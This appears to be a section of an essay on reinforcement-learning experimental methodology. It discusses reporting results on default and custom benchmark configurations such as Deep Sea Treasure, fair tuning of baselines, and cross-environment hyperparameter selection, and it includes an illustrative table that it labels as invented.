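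A direct test of whether configuration files help would assign independent teams to reproduce a random sample of published experiments. Half of the teams would receive the paper and its code, and the other half would also receive a complete configuration file. The organisers would compare how often each group obtained the published result, within a margin fixed in advance, and how long it took.

Until such a test is available, the best argument for these records is that a single field would have exposed some past failures. If the reward version had been listed beside each score, readers could have seen, without retraining either method, that MOORE and Soft Modularization had trained on different Meta-World rewards. In the comparison of PPO implementations, a list of wrappers would have shown that Tianshou's script measured scores after clipping the rewards. A record would have helped less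 to explain the low Baselines score in Chopper Command, because its cause is still unknown even though the code for all three implementations was public.

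## Whether reporting default and custom results makes comparison fair

A complete record can show that two papers ran different tasks, but it does not provide a score on a task they share. Cassimon and colleagues therefore say that anyone who uses their Deep Sea Treasure package should always report results on both default configurations, the original task and the version with fuel. Researchers may add results on custom configurations if they report the complete settings.

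The argument for reporting both default and custom results is that readers need the default results to compare a paper with earlier work, while researchers use the custom results to answer the paper's own question. Cassimon and colleagues warn that without default results, comparing an algorithm with other researchers' algorithms becomes very difficult or even impossible.

Such a link can last for years. *gTLO* compares its results with those of older methods that store values in a table, two of which reached hypervolumes of 938 and 1,040 out of a possible 1,155. With a reference point of 0 treasure and −25 time, the ten routes have a hypervolume of exactly 1,155 under the original treasure values and about 402 under the convex ones, so the maximum alone is good evidence that these papers used the original values. Both older methods found more than a weighted sum can, since it finds only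 the two end treasures, which together score 762.

The link is weaker for learning speed. Among the older methods that found the whole front, one needed 75,000 steps and another 1,250,000, but the faster one required some information about the front in advance.

### A custom treasure table

Suppose a group develops a method that trains a policy for each of many weighted sums of the objectives and tests it on the convex table, a custom configuration in the Cassimon package. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) made a similar choice in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithms search for solutions that are best under some weights, and the researchers changed the treasure values so that the most efficient route to every treasure was such a solution.

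The invented results below show how many of the ten best solutions each method finds. The baseline is an older weighted-sum method with a published result on the default table.

| Experiment (invented results) | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Default treasure values | 2 | 2 |
| Custom values, baseline keeps its published parameters | 10 | 6 |
| Custom values, baseline retuned | 10 | 9 |

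If the paper reports only the new method's result on the custom table, readers see ten solutions next to the baseline's published two. They can conclude that the new method can find every solution on the custom table, but not that it is better than the baseline, because no weighted sum can select more than two treasures on the default table.

The new method's default result corrects the misleading comparison. Both methods find two solutions on the default table, so the new method's apparent advantage may come entirely from the treasure values. However, two is the most a weighted sum can find on that table, so the default result cannot show which method is better at finding the solutions a weighted sum can reach. If the new method had found all ten solutions there, the reader would have learned that it can do something the baseline cannot.

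Rerunning the baseline on the custom table compares both methods on a task that can reveal a difference between them, and the gap shrinks from eight solutions to four. Part of the remaining gap may be due to tuning, because the baseline's learning rate suited treasures worth up to 124, while the custom ones are worth at most 23.7. After retuning, the baseline finds nine solutions. Of the original gap of eight, the treasure values account for four and the tuning for three. The remaining difference of one solution could be due to chance, which repeated runs would test.

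The rule requires the new method's default result but doesn't require anyone to rerun the baseline on the custom table. It therefore prevents one unfair comparison, but the comparison on the custom task can still be unfair. If a group claims that its method is better on a custom task and can run only one more experiment, rerunning the baseline on that task is more useful than running the new method on the default.

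### Tuning the baseline

In their 2023 guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers can show a new method solves a task by finding one set of tuning parameters that works, but to show that a baseline can't solve it, they have to show that no reasonable set works. The baseline therefore needs more tuning, but it usually gets less, because researchers know their own method best.

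In their Lunar Lander example, a simple agent called DeepQ seemed much better than a freely available DQN whose parameters suited another environment. DQN improved greatly once they retuned it for Lunar Lander.

The same problem has affected published comparisons. According to Castro, the paper that introduced Atari 100k reported that its method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow on the benchmark. Van Hasselt and colleagues later showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

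In their re-examination of the SAC paper, Patterson and colleagues also tuned its DDPG baseline. They used simpler random exploration and parameters that another library had published for HalfCheetah. DDPG did far better than in the SAC paper. When neither algorithm began with a phase of random actions, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. They also found a possible bug in one of the two environment wrappers that the original researchers might have used. The wrapper treated time limits as terminations, which may have put DDPG at a further disadvantage.

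As a minimum standard of fairness, Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of parameter settings for every method. If one method has a single parameter and another has two, researchers might try six values for the first and a three-by-two grid for the second. This is still imperfect, because six settings cover one parameter more thoroughly than they cover two. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no exact procedure for a perfectly fair search.

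Trying more settings for one method than for another can give it an advantage from luck alone. Suppose a method's parameters make no difference, its scores follow a bell curve, and a group tries 20 settings with one run each. The best score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true average. A baseline with one setting and one run has no such advantage. Scoring the chosen setting on new runs with new seeds removes the bias.

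Researchers can avoid much of the work of tuning a baseline by testing on a task for which its creators have already tuned it. The published parameters are a reasonable choice for the default configuration the creators used, but may be a poor one for someone else's custom configuration. Cassimon and colleagues do not mention this reason for reporting a default result, but it is a good one.

The largest measurement of how much tuning matters comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which covers ten offline-learning algorithms and 114 datasets, with about 200 parameter settings for most combinations. On 49 datasets, the paper compares its tuned versions with the original implementations, run with recommended or similar published parameters. Tuning moved IQL ahead of BCQ. In 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, scores varied more between parameter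 settings than between seeds.

That percentage depends on how widely the researchers searched, because a wide search includes many bad settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. On the robot-control and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize. Tuning every method with the same small number of trials can therefore produce good scores but rank the methods incorrectly.

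*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, reports an experiment with PPO in a small cyber-defence environment, using 20 agents per setting. Changing just the learning rate, discount factor or clip range from the Stable-Baselines3 default drastically changed final performance.

### One setting for every task

Authors who report default and custom results have to decide whether to tune each method separately for each configuration. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a procedure that allows each algorithm only one setting for all tasks:

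1. Run every parameter setting on every task a few times.
2. Convert each score to the percentage of runs on that task, by any algorithm with any setting, that did worse.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average percentage across the tasks.
4. Run the chosen setting many more times and report those results.

For example, suppose one setting beats 90% of runs on the default task and 30% on the custom task, an average of 60%, while another beats 70% on both. The procedure selects the second setting, even though the first does better on the default task.

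To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, 250 times with every setting. They treated these results as the truth and sampled from them to simulate 10,000 papers. With three tuning runs per setting, the procedure ranked the four algorithms correctly overall in every simulated paper. Tuning each algorithm separately for each task with three runs gave the wrong order on a task between 7% and 54% of the time. With 30 runs, the error rate was still 22% on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum.

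This comparison favors the new procedure. An overall ranking across six tasks is easier to get right than a ranking on one task, and even under the new procedure, conclusions about individual tasks were less consistent than the overall ranking. The new procedure also had 250 final runs per task, which took about 1,100 of its 1,762 processor hours. The conventional experiment with ten runs took 2,208 hours, but the stated running times imply that all of that time was spent on tuning. Researchers who tune separately for each task could also add a final stage, which would probably remove some of the new procedure's advantage.

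The stronger argument for reporting both default and custom results is that it shows which algorithms need retuning for every task. DeepQ looked reliable when Patterson and colleagues tuned it separately for each of six tasks. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions in Lunar Lander and Cliff World, although the ranking of the four algorithms stayed the same.

A group with a custom configuration could apply the tuning procedure to the default and custom tasks together, which would show whether one version of the method works on both. Tuning separately would show how well the method can do on each. Either result is useful as long as the paper states which one it reports and tunes the baseline the same way.

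Tuning only on the default and assuming the parameters will suit the custom task is riskier. When Patterson and colleagues chose parameters on two of the six tasks, the ranking across all six depended heavily on which two they picked, even with 100 tuning runs per setting.

Another approach is to measure how much a method depends on tuning, and Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) propose two metrics for this in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the techniques they studied for normalising PPO's advantage estimates raised performance but also made PPO more sensitive to its hyperparameters. A method that performs best after careful tuning can therefore be the worse choice for someone who can't tune it.

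### Objections to the default result

Libraries have different defaults, so two groups could both follow the rule and still have no result in common, for instance if one used the Cassimon package and the other used MO-Gymnasium. Authors therefore have to name the library and version, and choose a default that earlier papers used. For Deep Sea Treasure, they can run both tables. The Farama Foundation's *Available environments* page from an older MO-Gymnasium release lists the original values under a separate name, `deep-sea-treasure-concave-v0`.

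A default may also contain a fault, such as Ant's missing contact forces. Researchers can then report results on the faulty version for comparison with old scores and draw conclusions from the corrected one. Other defaults are debatable choices. In Andrew Moore's original Mountain Car, the agent chose from a continuous range of actions and received a reward at the goal. Sutton and Barto changed both, and their version was standard for over 20 years. According to Patterson and colleagues, Gym then added its 200-step limit to improve the performance of neural-network learners. A score on that default is comparable with many others, but the task favours those learners.

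Easy default settings are still useful for detecting problems. In Mountain Car, an older method with hand-designed features finds a good policy within about a dozen episodes, while DQN learns much more slowly and settles on a worse policy. But if two methods both solve an easy default, their success provides no evidence about which is better.

The objection that the rule requires too much compute is harder to answer. Following it for one custom version of Deep Sea Treasure takes three sets of runs for the new method and at least one more for the baseline. This is feasible on a small grid but not always on Atari. If a group splits a fixed compute budget equally between two configurations, each gets half as many runs, and the standard error of each average rises by about 41%. A few default runs can still detect a complete failure, so the group could use most of its compute for the task its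 claim is about.

Researchers may also tune their methods to a shared default until the improvements no longer carry over to other tasks. A custom result offers some protection, especially if they do not retune their methods for it. But researchers may also unintentionally tailor a custom task to one method. Patterson and colleagues describe a researcher who finds that DQN performs poorly at swinging up a pendulum and adds time limits and random starting states until it can learn. The new task may then favour DQN over other algorithms.

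*JumpStart* shows how much the choice of tasks can affect which algorithm wins. The researchers drew random subsets of their 57 robot-control and navigation datasets and checked whether the overall winner still came first. A different algorithm won on both summary measures in 24.7% of subsets of ten and 15.5% of subsets of 20. Requiring everyone to report default results limits the freedom to choose favourable tasks, which seems the best argument for the requirement.

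Some research questions have no meaningful default. Mossalam and colleagues wanted to know whether their algorithms could find many solutions that are best under some weights, but the original table has only two such solutions. Other researchers build a small environment to expose a single problem. Baird's counterexample has seven states and shows that a standard method of learning values can diverge. A default Atari score would add nothing to such a paper. A sensible exception would let authors omit default results if they explain why the default cannot answer their question and do not claim to outperform methods tested on it.

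### What benchmarks are for

The rule assumes that researchers want to know which algorithm performs better, but Jordan and colleagues doubt that this should be the main aim. They surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 131 compared performance on benchmarks, while 51 included an experiment on how an algorithm works. Because a reliable ranking can take so many runs, they want researchers to make weaker claims about rank and use benchmarks mainly to check that an idea still works outside a carefully controlled experiment. A default result suits that check, which needs less precision than a ranking.

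Castro also wants less emphasis on scores but sees more value in established benchmarks. He recommends that researchers state the choices an environment's default configuration leaves open: how the benchmark corresponds to the formal decision process, which discount factors they used for training and evaluation, how long they trained and why, and which tasks they used for tuning. Atari researchers have trained agents for between 400,000 and 200 million frames, and the ranking can depend on the length, so two papers that use the same default environment may still not be comparable. One group that developed an agent for the shortest runs also trained it for longer to check that it kept improving. This extends the idea of reporting both default and custom results to training time.

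Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms on another. This guards against overfitting, but it conflicts with the finding that tuning on two of six tasks gave unstable rankings. Five well-chosen Atari games may represent the others better than two of six dissimilar control tasks do, though this needs testing. He also prefers results for each game to averages, whereas the cross-environment procedure selects parameters by an average. Researchers can do both by choosing parameters on the average and publishing the result for every task.

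Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers also need a reason for choosing a benchmark. They say success on it should carry over to other environments with similar objectives, and their experiments with two versions of Hopper show that it may not. They ask researchers to identify measurable properties that make a task representative, such as how difficult it is to explore, instead of relying on labels like "legged robot". By this standard, being the default is not a sufficient reason to use a configuration. A researcher using Deep Sea Treasure might instead argue that the convex table represents problems in which extra time brings diminishing gains, while the original represents problems in which the largest gains take the longest to reach.

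Custom configurations are also useful for the kind of experiment that Jordan and colleagues favour. In the original table, the treasure 14 steps away is worth 50, and a weighted sum can select it only if its value is at least about 89.8. A researcher could raise that value in stages from 50 to 100 while keeping the other treasures' values fixed. A method based on weighted sums should miss the treasure below the threshold and be able to find it above, while a method that can find every solution on the Pareto front should find it at every stage. This experiment starts from the default table and would show why two methods differ as well as which one finds more treasures.
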